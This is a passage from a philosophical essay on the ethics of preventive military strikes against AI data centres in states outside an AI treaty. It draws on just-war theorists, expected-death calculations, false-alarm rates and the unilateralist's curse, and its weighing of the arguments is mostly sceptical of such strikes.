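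The second premise is true, but it supports the coalition's case less than it seems to. An agreement among its neighbours doesn't bind the village, but the village still may not drown the town, because the duty not to kill one's neighbours doesn't depend on signing anything. That makes the agreement irrelevant to the argument, since a dam on bad rock would be just as deadly if the village had signed. If the village built a sound dam in defiance of the agreement, its neighbours might have a grievance, but they would have no reason to dynamite it.

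A coalition would therefore have to show that a particular project endangers people, not just that it has exceeded MIRI's deliberately cautious limit on training runs.

### Responsibility without ill will

Michael Walzer's account of first strikes would not permit an attack on the dam. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer allows a state to strike before an attack is imminent if it faces a "sufficient threat", meaning that an enemy clearly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and will become much more dangerous if the state waits. His example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had moved its army into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had announced that if there was a war, the goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer doubts that Egypt meant to start the fighting. He still thinks Israel's fear was just,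 because Israel was in danger and Nasser had intended to endanger it.

The villagers are building the dam, and waiting will make matters worse, but they want electricity and do not want to drown anyone. Walzer rejects purely preventive attacks because they kill soldiers "engaged in entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities". That objection seems to apply even more strongly to an attack on civilian engineers.

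One reply is that intent matters only as a sign of what will happen. An army with no hostile purpose will probably stay in its barracks, but weak rock gives way whatever the builders want. When the danger is an accident, a geological survey could therefore take the place of hostile intent in Walzer's account. This answers the question of evidence well, but it doesn't show that the builders have lost their right not to be attacked.

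McMahan separates the two questions with another invented case. A genetic test shows that a five-year-old boy has a more than 99 per cent chance of becoming a serial killer, whatever treatment he gets. McMahan thinks it might be permissible to lock him away, as a kind of quarantine. But this would wrong the boy, because he has done nothing, and his jailers would owe him as normal and happy a life as they could provide. They could not kill him just to be safer, though McMahan allows that killing him might be proportionate if nothing else would save his victims.

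*Preventive war is wrong*, a Peace Research Institute Oslo piece on the recent attacks on Iran, argues that justice cannot punish people for what they might do. The distinction also answers part of this objection. The town isn't trying to punish the village, so it can accept that principle and still want to breach the dam. It would then have to admit, as with the boy, that it might be wronging the people it harmed.

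McMahan's later work offers the coalition a way to avoid that admission. He calls people liable to defensive harm if they have lost the right not to be harmed because they are responsible for an unjust threat. In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, he argues that a person can be responsible without being at fault. For example, a careful driver is taking her well-kept car to the cinema when a freak event sends it out of control towards a pedestrian, who can save himself only by killing her. McMahan thinks he may kill her. She chose an activity that she knew carried a small risk of killing someone, so it is fairer for her to bear the harm than for him.

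McMahan applies similar reasoning to soldiers who enlisted for good reasons and do not know that their leaders are planning an unjust war. He thinks that their well-grounded belief that they would fight only in just wars frees them from blame, but that if it is false, they are still liable to attack. By the same reasoning, the village engineers would be liable if the rock is going to fail, however carefully they surveyed it. If the rock is sound, they threaten nobody, and the town has no right to harm them. On McMahan's view, then, whether AI developers are liable to attack depends on the scientific question that the two sides cannot settle.

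Many people reject his verdict on the driver, as he acknowledges. She did what every careful driver does, and it seems more natural to call her unlucky than to say that she has lost a right. An AI developer's position is worse than hers in one respect, because scientists have publicly warned about superintelligence, while nobody could have warned her about a freak event. It is better in another, because she alone put the car on the road, while a training run depends on hundreds of people, most of whom could leave without stopping it.

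The coalition might also be wrong about the facts, and the holdout might be partly to blame for the mistake. Suppose the dam is sound but the village has turned away every inspector. McMahan describes a horror fan whose friends hire an actor to burst in on him dressed as a killer. The fan, who is carrying a gun, shoots the actor dead. McMahan finds it hard to believe that the actor was liable to be killed, since he posed no threat. But he suggests that people who knowingly make themselves look dangerous may have less to complain about when others believe they are. A government that kept inspectors out of a harmless data centre would be in that position, but its engineers and guards would not be unless they had helped to make the decision.

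### The director, the engineer, the guard and the neighbour

A bomb kills whoever is nearby, but the people in and around a data centre differ greatly in their responsibility for it. McMahan thinks liability comes in degrees. The less responsible people are, the more serious the danger must be before anyone may harm them to prevent it.

Suppose a project's director has read the warnings, privately thinks there is a real chance that the system will kill millions, and continues because she wants to be first. McMahan argues that an innocent person shouldn't have to bear even a 10 per cent risk of murder to spare someone who is wrongfully considering it, and the director's moral position is not much better than the would-be murderer's. But on his account, even a guilty person is liable only to harm that helps to avert the danger. Killing the director probably wouldn't help, because the company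 would appoint someone else. A coalition would therefore have no reason to kill her. It could freeze her money and bar her from travelling, and a country with jurisdiction could arrest her.

The engineer has studied the system and sincerely believes it is safe. If he is wrong, he resembles the careful driver, except that he may also have a good reason for his work, such as finding new medicines. McMahan thinks a good reason protects someone only if the act is justified given all the facts, and building a machine that kills everyone would not be. Even so, the engineer is one contributor among hundreds and has acted in good faith, so he is at most slightly liable. The coalition may destroy his equipment and ruin years of his work, but it should not aim at him, and it should make real sacrifices to avoid killing him, for example by striking when the building is nearly empty.

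The guard at the facility's gate is a conscript who knows nothing about the computers inside. McMahan, in *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, considers soldiers at their bases in peacetime whose leaders are secretly planning an unjust war. He thinks most of them are liable to attack, because they chose to join or let themselves be conscripted and would carry out the plan, but that anyone forced into the army at gunpoint is not. The case for attacking the guard is weaker still, since he will not cause the catastrophe himself and contributes only by keeping saboteurs out. A raiding party may tie him up, but it may shoot him only if there is no other way in and a vast number of lives depend on it.

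The neighbour, asleep in a flat across the road, has done nothing. McMahan allows people to kill someone like her only out of necessity, as the lesser evil. Those saved must outnumber those killed, and by a wide margin if the attackers use the deaths as a means, as they would if they bombed the flats to frighten the government. The same applies to the family below the dam. Even a strike that was right on balance would wrong them, and the attackers would owe compensation to any survivors.

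McMahan thinks necessity will hardly ever justify a preventive war. Such a war is almost certain to kill people, while the harm it is meant to prevent is speculative, so he thinks only dangers that are "near-apocalyptic in magnitude" could outweigh the deaths. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence believe they face such a danger. His argument would rule out most other cases for preventive war but not theirs, though they would still have to show that the catastrophe is likely enough to justify an attack.

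The coalition has one advantage over the governments in most of McMahan's examples, because its target is a building full of machines. A preventive war is usually an attack on soldiers, whose deaths are part of the plan. A strike on a data centre would work just as well if the building were empty. McMahan finds a very strong case for Israel's attack on Osirak, partly because it was aimed at a reactor and, he writes, caused no casualties, but the attack killed eleven people. His case may still hold, but those deaths need the same justification as any others. He also notes that the raid did not lead to a full-scale war. If a strike on a data centre led to one, the coalition would soon be fighting soldiers who had no connection with the project.

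Attackers could reduce deaths by giving a warning. The town can ring a bell and wait for the watchman and the family to leave, because the villagers can't move the dam. But a coalition that announced when it would strike would give the operators time to move their chips and copy the model. It would therefore be tempted to strike without warning, which would put the guard and the neighbour at greater risk of being killed.

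### Who is entitled to act

Even if the town is right about the dam, someone could ask why the town should get to decide. Walzer argues that states have no police to call, so they may have to fight sooner than an individual would. McMahan similarly explains that domestic law can forbid preventive killing because the police are supposed to make it unnecessary. But a place without police usually also lacks a judge who could tell the town it had misread the survey.

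Kaufman (2005), in *What's Wrong With Preventive War?*, therefore gives the authority to use preventive force to the UN Security Council. Individual states would regain it only if the Council failed completely. A coalition blocked by one veto would probably claim that it had. The town could make its own claim more credible by agreeing beforehand to accept the judgment of engineers from another valley, who would neither drown nor get any electricity.

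The coalition's own history makes its claim harder to accept. The town's objection to the dam would also be weaker if the town had run its own dam for twenty years and grown rich on the power. India has long made a similar complaint about the NPT and its five nuclear powers. Under an AI treaty, the United States and China would be telling poorer countries to stop short of a point that American and Chinese companies had approached first.

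MIRI's draft treaty is fairer than the NPT in one way, since it would forbid the two great powers from building superintelligence too. But they would keep the models they already have and control the technical rules. A country that joined late would be accepting limits designed by the states that had gained most while AI development was unrestricted.

The dam is just as dangerous despite this unfairness. A thief may still stop a murder, and the children in the town never chose to build anything. The complaint matters more when the town claims to have no alternative. If the town could have stopped the dam by sharing its electricity but refused because of the expense, it can't honestly say that dynamite was the only way. The members of an AI treaty would weaken their case in the same way if they kept the medicines and cheap computing to themselves and then bombed a country that wanted them.

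### When the other side reasons the same way

The villagers may hear about the dynamite and decide to raid the town first. A non-party could likewise decide to attack the coalition's clusters first, either because it suspects a secret project or because it fears living under two governments that control all advanced AI. McMahan raised this problem against the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought aggressive wars and had threatened the United States. Critics noticed that the United States also had such weapons, had recently fought aggressive wars and had threatened Iraq, but nobody in Washington thought this gave Iraq a right to attack.

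One could answer that only one side is defending itself against an unjust threat. If the rock is weak, the town is right and the village is wrong, even if their speeches sound alike. McMahan accepts this in principle. But he adds that most people in most countries believe the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are just, so governments would regularly misapply even a well-written rule.

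In *Preventive War* (2016), an essay first published in 2004, the philosopher David Luban defends the ban on using force first because it prevents wars, and rejects a general right of preventive war because it would make wars too frequent. *Preemption, Prevention and Predation* (Shue, 2005) explains how this happens. Where states generally do not strike first, each can safely wait, and because each is waiting, none has much reason to fear the others. Once every state may attack to prevent a future danger, a government has to worry that its rival will do so. The rival knows this and has more reason to attack first. Each can end up attacking, in self-defence, a state that was about to do the same.

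Shue makes an exception for terrorists who will try to kill people whatever anyone else does, since a threat can't make them more hostile. A well-meaning holdout, by contrast, wants prosperity and safety, and will react to threats of bombing, perhaps by hiding its clusters, hurrying the work or buying missiles. Luban's objection therefore applies more strongly to a government that intends no harm than to a fanatical enemy.

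Dipert (2021) disputes the prediction, using game-theory simulations to argue that letting every country follow a preventive policy would not produce more wars. This is a reason to doubt that the spiral is inevitable. But the results of such simulations depend on what the players stand to gain and how often they misjudge one another, and the failed search for weapons in Iraq suggests that real governments can misjudge badly.

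Luban allows preventive war against serious threats from rogue states, under certain conditions. He excludes threats whose gravity doesn't come from the target's intentional actions, because including them would permit too many wars. An AI accident seems to fall outside his exception. A coalition might reply that the holdout built the data centre on purpose, but people also build coal plants and virus laboratories on purpose, so that reading would again permit too many wars.

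David Rodin, an Oxford philosopher, thinks even Luban's exception goes too far. Byrne (2011) describes the dispute in a review of a collection of essays that Rodin edited with Shue. Luban compares a rogue state's preparations to a criminal conspiracy, which the police may break up before anyone carries out the crime. Rodin replies that every modern state has an army whose staff spend their time planning attacks, so "active preparation for war can be taken as a given for most states". If preparation were enough to justify an attack, attacking almost any state would be justified.

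An AI treaty could use a more specific trigger than war plans, such as a measured training run. This would answer part of Rodin's objection, unless the limit were as low as MIRI's. Rodin also denies that anyone can establish "the long-term balance of consequences" of a preventive war, and the unsettled dispute over what the Osirak raid achieved supports him. A government that waits can't foresee the consequences either, but it has not killed anyone because of an uncertain prediction.

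Byrne also reports the conditions that Shue later proposed for an early attack. The attack would have to do no more than remove the danger, be urgent, rest on well-verified intelligence, and follow principles that other countries could accept. A strike on a data centre might well meet the first two. To meet the third, the attacker would have to know what the chips were computing, and the fourth raises the reversal problem again.

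A coalition could do something about the fourth by opening its own clusters to the holdout's inspectors, just as the town can invite the village engineers to examine its dam. If the engineers found the dam safe and the village still refused to show its own, the two sides would no longer be in the same position. Under MIRI's draft, however, the coalition's technical body coordinates the inspections, so an outsider would largely have to trust that body's findings.

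### Lawful force and violence

Yudkowsky's comparison of airstrikes with law enforcement rests on a distinction between lawful force and violence. He argues that in ordinary speech "violence" means force that people can't foresee or avoid, whereas lawful force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". His point is that people are better off knowing how to stay safe, even under unjust rules. He does not claim that predictability makes force just. A law that takes two thirds of a peasant's harvest is still a bad law, even though the peasant can foresee the soldiers coming and avoid them by handing it over.

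He is right about that, but a protection racket can be just as predictable, since a shopkeeper knows what to pay the gangsters and that they will leave his shop alone if he does. People usually expect law to be more than predictable. They expect the lawmakers to have some authority over them and to live under the same rules, and they expect a chance to be heard before anyone punishes them. The valley's agreement gave the village none of this, and an AI treaty would give a non-party none of it either. Force against either could be orderly and well publicized without being lawful in the sense that makes most people willing to obey.

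The fact that governments would be using the force also does little to justify it. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that Parliament's use of force against King Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament was upholding norms the king had broken, not because it was already part of the state. By that standard, a coalition would need to show that the holdout had broken a rule they both accepted. The rule against endangering one's neighbours might qualify, but a limit on training runs that the holdout had refused would not.

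An airstrike can also be avoidable for a government but not for the people it kills. The rulers of a non-party can prevent the strike by closing the data centre, and the director can resign. But a conscript guard risks prison if he leaves his post, and a neighbour has no say in what happens at the data centre. Unless somebody warns them in time, the strike is, for them, much like the violence that Yudkowsky contrasts with law.

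The coalition would do better to describe a strike as defence rather than law enforcement, since the five premises are about defence. But individuals can defend themselves too, so a private person who feared superintelligence might claim the same right. Yudkowsky replies that such an attack would be as useless as killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, however desperate the parent was.

McMahan's account supports that answer, because it permits defensive harm only where the harm helps to avert the threat. Someone who attacks an executive or a laboratory leaves the rest of the industry running, so the attack defends nobody. The attacker also acts on a belief that no one else has checked. An attack by a government must also help to avert the threat. If a coalition bombed one cluster while a member secretly trained a similar model, the coalition would kill the people in the building and leave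 everyone else in as much danger as before.

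## How probability and severity bear on the decision

On McMahan's account, an attack that kills innocent people as the lesser evil must save more lives than it takes. A government can't know beforehand how many lives a strike would save, because the facility might never cause a catastrophe and the strike might not prevent one. It can only estimate how many deaths to expect with and without a strike. Those estimates depend on the chance and size of a catastrophe, which supporters of a ban on superintelligence mostly discuss, and also on how well the strike works and any conflict it starts.

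### Counting expected deaths

Let p be the chance that a facility, left alone, causes a catastrophe, and H the number of people the catastrophe would kill. The expected number of deaths is then pH. For example, a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive today gives 83 million expected deaths. This figure is an average over imaginary repetitions, since in reality either everyone dies or nobody does.

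A strike kills D people and removes a share e of the danger, which leaves a chance of p(1 − e). It also has a chance q of starting a wider war that would kill W people. The expected number of deaths with a strike is therefore D + qW + p(1 − e)H. That is lower than pH only if

p > (D + qW) / (eH)

Suppose the strike kills 1,000 people, roughly the death toll Iranian officials gave after the June 2025 war, and removes a fifth of the danger (e = 0.2).

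| Deaths in the catastrophe (H) | Chance of a wider war (q) | Deaths in that war (W) | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 billion | 1% | 100 million | 0.06% |
| 8.3 billion | 10% | 1 billion | 6% |
| 100,000 | None | – | 5% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 100 million | No probability is enough |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1 billion | No probability is enough |

If p is 1 per cent and H is everyone, the expected toll without a strike is 83 million. With a strike, it is about 67 million at the lower risk of war and 166 million at the higher one. Two governments could therefore agree completely about AI and still disagree about bombing if one of them thinks a large war is more likely. Such a war would be most likely if the target or its ally had nuclear weapons.

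A disaster that killed 100,000 people would be among the worst industrial accidents in history. Yet a strike with an e of 0.2 could save at most 20,000 of them on average, while a 1 per cent chance of a war that killed 100 million would mean a million deaths on average. Even if the disaster were certain without the strike, the chance of such a war would have to be below about 1 in 5,300 for the strike to save lives on balance.

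When H is everyone, the number of people killed in the strike itself hardly affects the result. If the strike killed 50,000 people instead of 1,000, the lowest threshold in the table would rise only from 0.060 to 0.063 per cent. A planner who relied on this calculation alone would have almost no reason to wait until the building was empty, so the rights of the guard and the neighbour have to be a separate limit on the decision.

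### How much of the danger a strike removes

The value of e is as important as p and harder to guess. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent before the strike and 8 per cent after it, e is 0.2. If the operators have a second site and a copy of the half-trained model, e might be only 0.05, and the two thresholds for extinction rise to 0.24 per cent and 24 per cent. If e is 0.01, the first threshold is 1.2 per cent and the second is above 100 per cent, so no probability of catastrophe would justify a strike that carried the higher risk of war.

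Most strikes gain time, which helps only if somebody uses it. If a strike delays a project by a year, and negotiators have a 20 per cent chance of closing it for good in that year, then e is about 0.2. If nobody negotiates, e is close to zero, even if the strike destroyed the facility. Other developers can also shorten the delay. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban worldwide, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Similarly, a strike on the leading outsider gains no more time than the second outsider needs to catch up.

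A strike can also raise the chance of catastrophe, which makes e negative. Suppose the surviving engineers move underground, hurry and drop their safety checks, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 10 to 12 per cent. Then e is −0.2, and the strike increases the expected deaths from both catastrophe and war. A larger H makes such a strike worse. The Osirak raid may have made e negative in Iraq.

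Someone who thinks doom is nearly certain can accept a much smaller e. If p is 100 per cent, a strike with a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that kills a billion people needs to remove only about 1.2 per cent of the danger. This helps explain why Yudkowsky can accept some risk of nuclear retaliation that looks reckless to people who share his fears but are less confident in them, although even he needs e to be positive.

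### False alarms

A government also has to find the dangerous sites, and it will sometimes pick harmless ones. Suppose satellites and informants turn up 1,000 suspicious sites in states outside the treaty, and 20 of them (2 per cent) are dangerous. If analysts flag 90 per cent of the dangerous sites and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the harmless ones, they will flag 18 dangerous sites and 49 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 67 flagged sites, or about 27 per cent, are dangerous. Most of the alarms are false, even though the analysts usually judge a site correctly, because harmless sites are so much more common.

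If a truly dangerous site has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity, a flagged site has about a 2.7 per cent chance, because 49 of the 67 flagged sites are harmless. At the 6 per cent threshold, a government should therefore not strike a site until it has confirmed that the site is dangerous. At the 0.06 per cent threshold, the calculation supports bombing all 67 sites, including the harmless ones, which would kill 67,000 people. If each strike had an independent 1 per cent chance of starting a war, the chance of at least one war would be 49 per cent.

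A conclusive inspection would spare the harmless sites. But at the lower risk of war, the government should wait for one only if the chance of losing its opportunity to act in the meantime is below about 1.7 per cent. When H is this large, even a small chance of acting too late outweighs nearly all the harm of bombing a harmless site.

A second check with the same error rates would also flag about 16 of the 18 dangerous sites, but only two or three of the 49 harmless ones. The chance that a twice-flagged site is dangerous would rise to 87 per cent. These figures hold only if the two checks make their mistakes independently.

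American intelligence on Iraq shows how easily that assumption fails. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in an official estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the case on biological weapons rested on reports of mobile laboratories, which seemed to come from several informants. A commission appointed by President Bush found in 2005 that virtually all the information had come from one Iraqi in Germany, codenamed Curveball, whom the Americans had not been able to question properly before the war. He later admitted making the story up. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

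The analysts had good reason to be suspicious at first, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had lied to inspectors. But they came to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. In the example of the 1,000 sites, that amounts to flagging every site whatever the satellites show. The agency would never miss a dangerous site, but the chance that a flagged site was dangerous would fall from 27 to 2 per cent, the same as for any site picked at random.

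In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* (2006), the philosopher Randall Dipert thinks that uncertainty limits preventive war but does not rule it out. He considers a preventive attack permissible if the threat to a nation is substantial, its adversary will eventually attack without justification, and waiting would seriously increase the risk. The government must also have strong, objective grounds for believing each of these things. Dipert argues that some cases will meet any reasonable standard of evidence, and that better surveillance will make such cases more common.

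Together, those four conditions are demanding. If they are independent, a government that is 90 per cent sure of each should be only 66 per cent sure that all of them hold. Dipert's example is a violent neighbour who has attacked you before, has sworn to do it again, and has just received a weapon such as a mortar, which you learn about from the delivery man. After Curveball, a careful reader might want a second source to confirm the delivery man's account.

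Waxman (2009), in *The Use of Force Against States*, suggests a narrow exception to the need for Security Council approval, which would allow force against a state that might have weapons of mass destruction if the attacker's assessment was objectively reasonable. He recognises that deciding how much certainty is reasonable means choosing which mistakes to risk. MIRI's draft leaves that choice to the party that wants to strike.

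### When any one of several governments may strike

Suppose five treaty parties could each bomb a suspected data centre that is harmless. Each studies the evidence carefully and has only a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to attack. If their errors are independent and any of them may act alone, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. With twenty such parties, it would be about 64 per cent.

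Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, several well-meaning agents each estimate the value of an action, with some random error. Their estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic agent decides whether the action happens. If the action's net harm equals the typical size of the errors, there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of four agents goes ahead. For a preventive strike, the agent most optimistic about its value is the government most afraid of the facility or least afraid of war.

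Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb. He decided to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues and so helped start the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

A government can correct for the curse without consulting anyone. Before it strikes, it should ask why the others, with similar evidence, have held back. It should also require a larger expected benefit than if it were the only state able to act. Governments that can communicate could vote instead. If three of the five had to agree, the chance of a wrong strike would fall from 23 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

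A veto creates the opposite problem. If all five had to agree to a necessary strike, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the chance of it being blocked would again be 23 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues give the Security Council as an example. A majority vote makes both errors less likely, though Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should have a vote. They note arguments for including everyone the action would affect, which here would include the holdout, and for excluding a state that intends to go ahead whatever the result.

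One objection, made in the forum reply *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that lone dissenters have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War when most of his peers would not have, but they answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A simpler answer for airstrikes is that nobody can undo a bombing the way a newspaper can correct a bad leak.

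The assumption of independent errors is more doubtful. Governments share intelligence and read the same scientific reports, so all five may be wrong together. If their errors coincide, the chance of a wrong strike falls towards 5 per cent even if each may act alone, but a vote would not reduce it further. Before the invasion of Iraq, several Western intelligence services believed that Saddam had kept banned weapons. Outside inspectors with their own evidence would have been more useful than another friendly government's vote.

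### Costs, benefits and rogue states

Economists and lawyers have made similar calculations about ordinary wars. *Posner forgets himself again* (2005), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes an example from the American judge Richard Posner. In the example, an enemy has a 50 per cent chance of attacking later and doing damage of 100, so the expected loss is 50. Spending 15 on defence would cut the expected loss to 20, for a total expected cost of 35. A preventive strike that cost 5 and removed the threat completely would therefore be worth it.

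The example assumes that the strike always works. If the strike removed only a fifth of the danger, the government would still need its defences. It would pay 5 for the strike and 15 for defence and still expect a loss of 16, for a total of 36. That is slightly worse than not striking, even before counting any risk of a wider war.

In his *Preventive War Commentary* (2004), Richard Posner accepted that the failure to find forbidden weapons in Iraq showed how hard it is to judge the likelihood and size of a future threat, but he did not think this was a compelling argument against preventive war. The sociologist Kieran Healy, in *Invading the Moon* (2004), objected that it made no sense to admit the numbers were arbitrary and then use them anyway. He also pointed out that an enemy makes its own calculations. Both q and e depend on what the enemy expects the government to do, so it is a mistake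 for the government to treat them as fixed.

Posner's son Eric and another law professor, Alan Sykes, give the fuller economic account. In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (2005), they modelled a state's decision to attack a "rogue" state and argued that under certain conditions the law might properly widen self-defence to include acting first. Their textbook *Economic Foundations of International Law* (2013) compares a rogue state to a criminal. Domestic courts can fine or imprison criminals, but a rogue state will not pay a fine unless somebody can make it, economic sanctions often hurt its people more than its leaders, and those leaders usually go to prison only after losing a war. Posner and Sykes conclude that force, or a credible threat of it, will often be essential, though they treat the question of when to use it separately.

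They explicitly limit their argument to states that do nothing productive and whose aggression harms the world more than it benefits the aggressor. That description fits a state planning an invasion fairly well, but not a company trying to cure diseases. To apply their approach to such a company, a coalition would have to count the benefits it destroyed. If a strike prevented the development of medicines that would have saved a million lives on average, the lower extinction threshold would double, from 0.06 to 0.12 per cent. A one-in-eight-hundred chance of killing everyone would still outweigh the medicines, but the same chance of a smaller disaster might not.

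The economist John Quiggin (2004), in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, argued that governments would get better results by following a rule against preventive war than by calculating the risks case by case, because they know little and tend to overestimate their own abilities. He thought uncertainty about the consequences of staying at peace did not weaken the case for caution. His rule is persuasive for conventional threats, because countries can recover from them and learn. It is less persuasive if a single mistake could make recovery impossible, and the dispute about AI is largely about whether one could.

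### Doyle's four standards

Michael Doyle, a political scientist and former UN official, offers a middle way between a fixed rule and a calculation. He thinks the *Caroline* test is too strict, because it allows little more than a reflexive response, and the Bush administration's policy of preventive war was too loose. Columbia Law School's *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book* notes that the policy could have justified attacking the Soviet Union and China just before they acquired nuclear weapons.

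Doyle proposes four standards, and a Cato Institute review quotes his definitions. Lethality is the likely loss of life if nobody removes the threat, and likelihood is the chance that the threat will materialise. Legitimacy covers proportionality, necessity and careful deliberation. In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Striking First* (2008), he explained that the fourth standard, legality, means asking whether the target has broken the law and whether the response stays as close to the law as possible. He thinks the 1962 naval blockade of Cuba was justified prevention, but an invasion would not have been. By the same standards, he considers the 2003 invasion of Iraq unjustified because sanctions were already working.

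Doyle's lethality and likelihood correspond to H and p, but he does not multiply them, and he calls his standards an aid to deliberation, "not a recipe". In the formula, a large enough H makes up for any weakness in the evidence. Doyle instead requires a threat to be both lethal enough and likely enough. He judges likelihood partly from a state's behaviour, such as its declared intentions, its record of aggression and its refusal to give guarantees. A well-meaning state that stayed outside an AI treaty would look harmless by the first two measures, but worse by the third if it kept inspectors out.

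Doyle does not specify how likely a threat must be to justify action, so two governments could apply his standards honestly and disagree. He relies on procedure to settle this. In his example of a terrorist group with a nuclear weapon, an American president would first take the evidence to Congress and the Security Council. If an unreasonable veto blocked action, the president could return to Congress, order a limited strike, and then submit to investigations by a national and an international commission. McMahan largely agrees but thinks Doyle overlooks an important moral constraint on preventive war.

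### Acting on a 1 per cent chance

The best-known attempt to set a probability threshold came from Vice President Dick Cheney. *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), by the journalist Ron Suskind, describes his response in November 2001 to intelligence that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance of this, the United States had to treat it as a certainty when deciding how to respond.

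A government can rationally act on a 1 per cent chance of an attack, just as people insure their houses against much smaller risks. But if it treats that chance as a certainty, it may accept far too many deaths to prevent the attack. If a bomb would kill 100,000 people, a 1 per cent chance of it amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. A government that thought the attack certain might accept a response that killed up to 100,000 people, a hundred times as many as the risk could justify.

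The official strategy of 2002 was more moderate. Brookings (2016) quotes its claim that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction", even when the time and place of an attack are uncertain. This is roughly the formula, in which a large H can compensate for a low p. Brookings describes the principle as the basis for invading Iraq six months later. The administration also misjudged the harm the invasion would cause. Iraq Body Count, a project that records reported deaths, has documented more than 180,000 civilians killed since the invasion. Even if Saddam had kept his weapons, the government would have had to weigh that toll against the harm he was likely to do with them.

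Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle, which would forbid any action that might cause serious harm, gives no guidance because inaction can cause serious harm too. He applies this criticism to both terrorism and environmental precaution. The principle would not help a coalition decide whether to bomb a data centre, since bombing would risk war and holding back would risk catastrophe. Sunstein thinks people overlook the fact that both choices carry risks because a vivid disaster makes them forget to ask how likely it is.

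He defends a narrower form of precaution for cases where the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can put a probability on it. People should then lean towards the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, while paying attention to costs and to any new dangers. The principle would support a strike only if the strike was sure to end the project, and an e of 0.2 is far short of that. Extinction is worse than even a nuclear war, but the worst outcome of an uncertain strike is a nuclear war followed by extinction. The principle gives better support to a treaty that all the leading developers accept.

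### What experts think the chance is

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Thirty-eight per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. The median answer was 5 per cent. In the same year Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, estimated a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Amodei of Anthropic has given figures from 10 to 25 per cent for the chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation.

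Estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction vary enormously. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio, has put the risk below 0.01 per cent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI specialists and 0.38 per cent among forecasters with strong records on other questions. The participants spent months reading one another's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged.

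LeCun's figure is below both extinction thresholds in the table, and Bengio's is above both. The survey median and the two tournament medians fall between 0.06 and 6 per cent. For someone whose estimate is in that range, the decision depends on the chance of war and the value of e, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of either.

These estimates also concern AI as a whole, while p is the chance that one facility causes the catastrophe. If a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over 100 similar projects, each would carry about 0.1 per cent. If a treaty had closed the other 99, the remaining project might carry much more of the total risk, though probably not if it had only 1,000 chips and 2025 algorithms. The survey's 5 per cent assumes that somebody has already built a machine that outperforms people at everything, so an estimate of p has to multiply that figure by the chance that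 the particular project gets that far.

Nobody can check the estimates against a record of past cases. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident partly by counting accidents over thousands of years of combined operation. No one has built a superintelligence, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. If 100 powerful models have caused no catastrophe, the risk from each could still be as high as about 3 per cent by standard statistical methods. It would take 5,000 harmless models to bring that limit down to 0.06 per cent, and even those would be weak evidence about a new kind of machine. The estimates are informed opinions based on arguments about how such a machine would behave.

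Scher and colleagues consider a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is a strong argument for regulating AI at home but a weaker one for bombing, because domestic reactor safety rules have almost no chance of starting a war.

A coalition that wants to use these numbers must also decide how to combine them. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the most pessimistic experts are right that the risk is 95 per cent, and a nine-in-ten chance that the risk is 0.01 per cent. Its overall estimate is then about 9.5 per cent, almost all of it from a view it thinks is probably wrong. This is the correct way to calculate an average, but it gives great influence to whoever claims the highest risk.

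### Very small chances of very large harm

If H is large enough, almost any p will exceed the threshold. A satire that Healy quotes, by a blogger called the Medium Lobster, applies this reasoning to an invasion from the moon. It puts the probability at 5 in a billion and the harm, including the end of all life, at 3 trillion, which gives an expected harm of 15,000. Blowing up the moon would cause a harm of only 1,000, mostly from falling debris, so the Medium Lobster concludes that we must destroy it.

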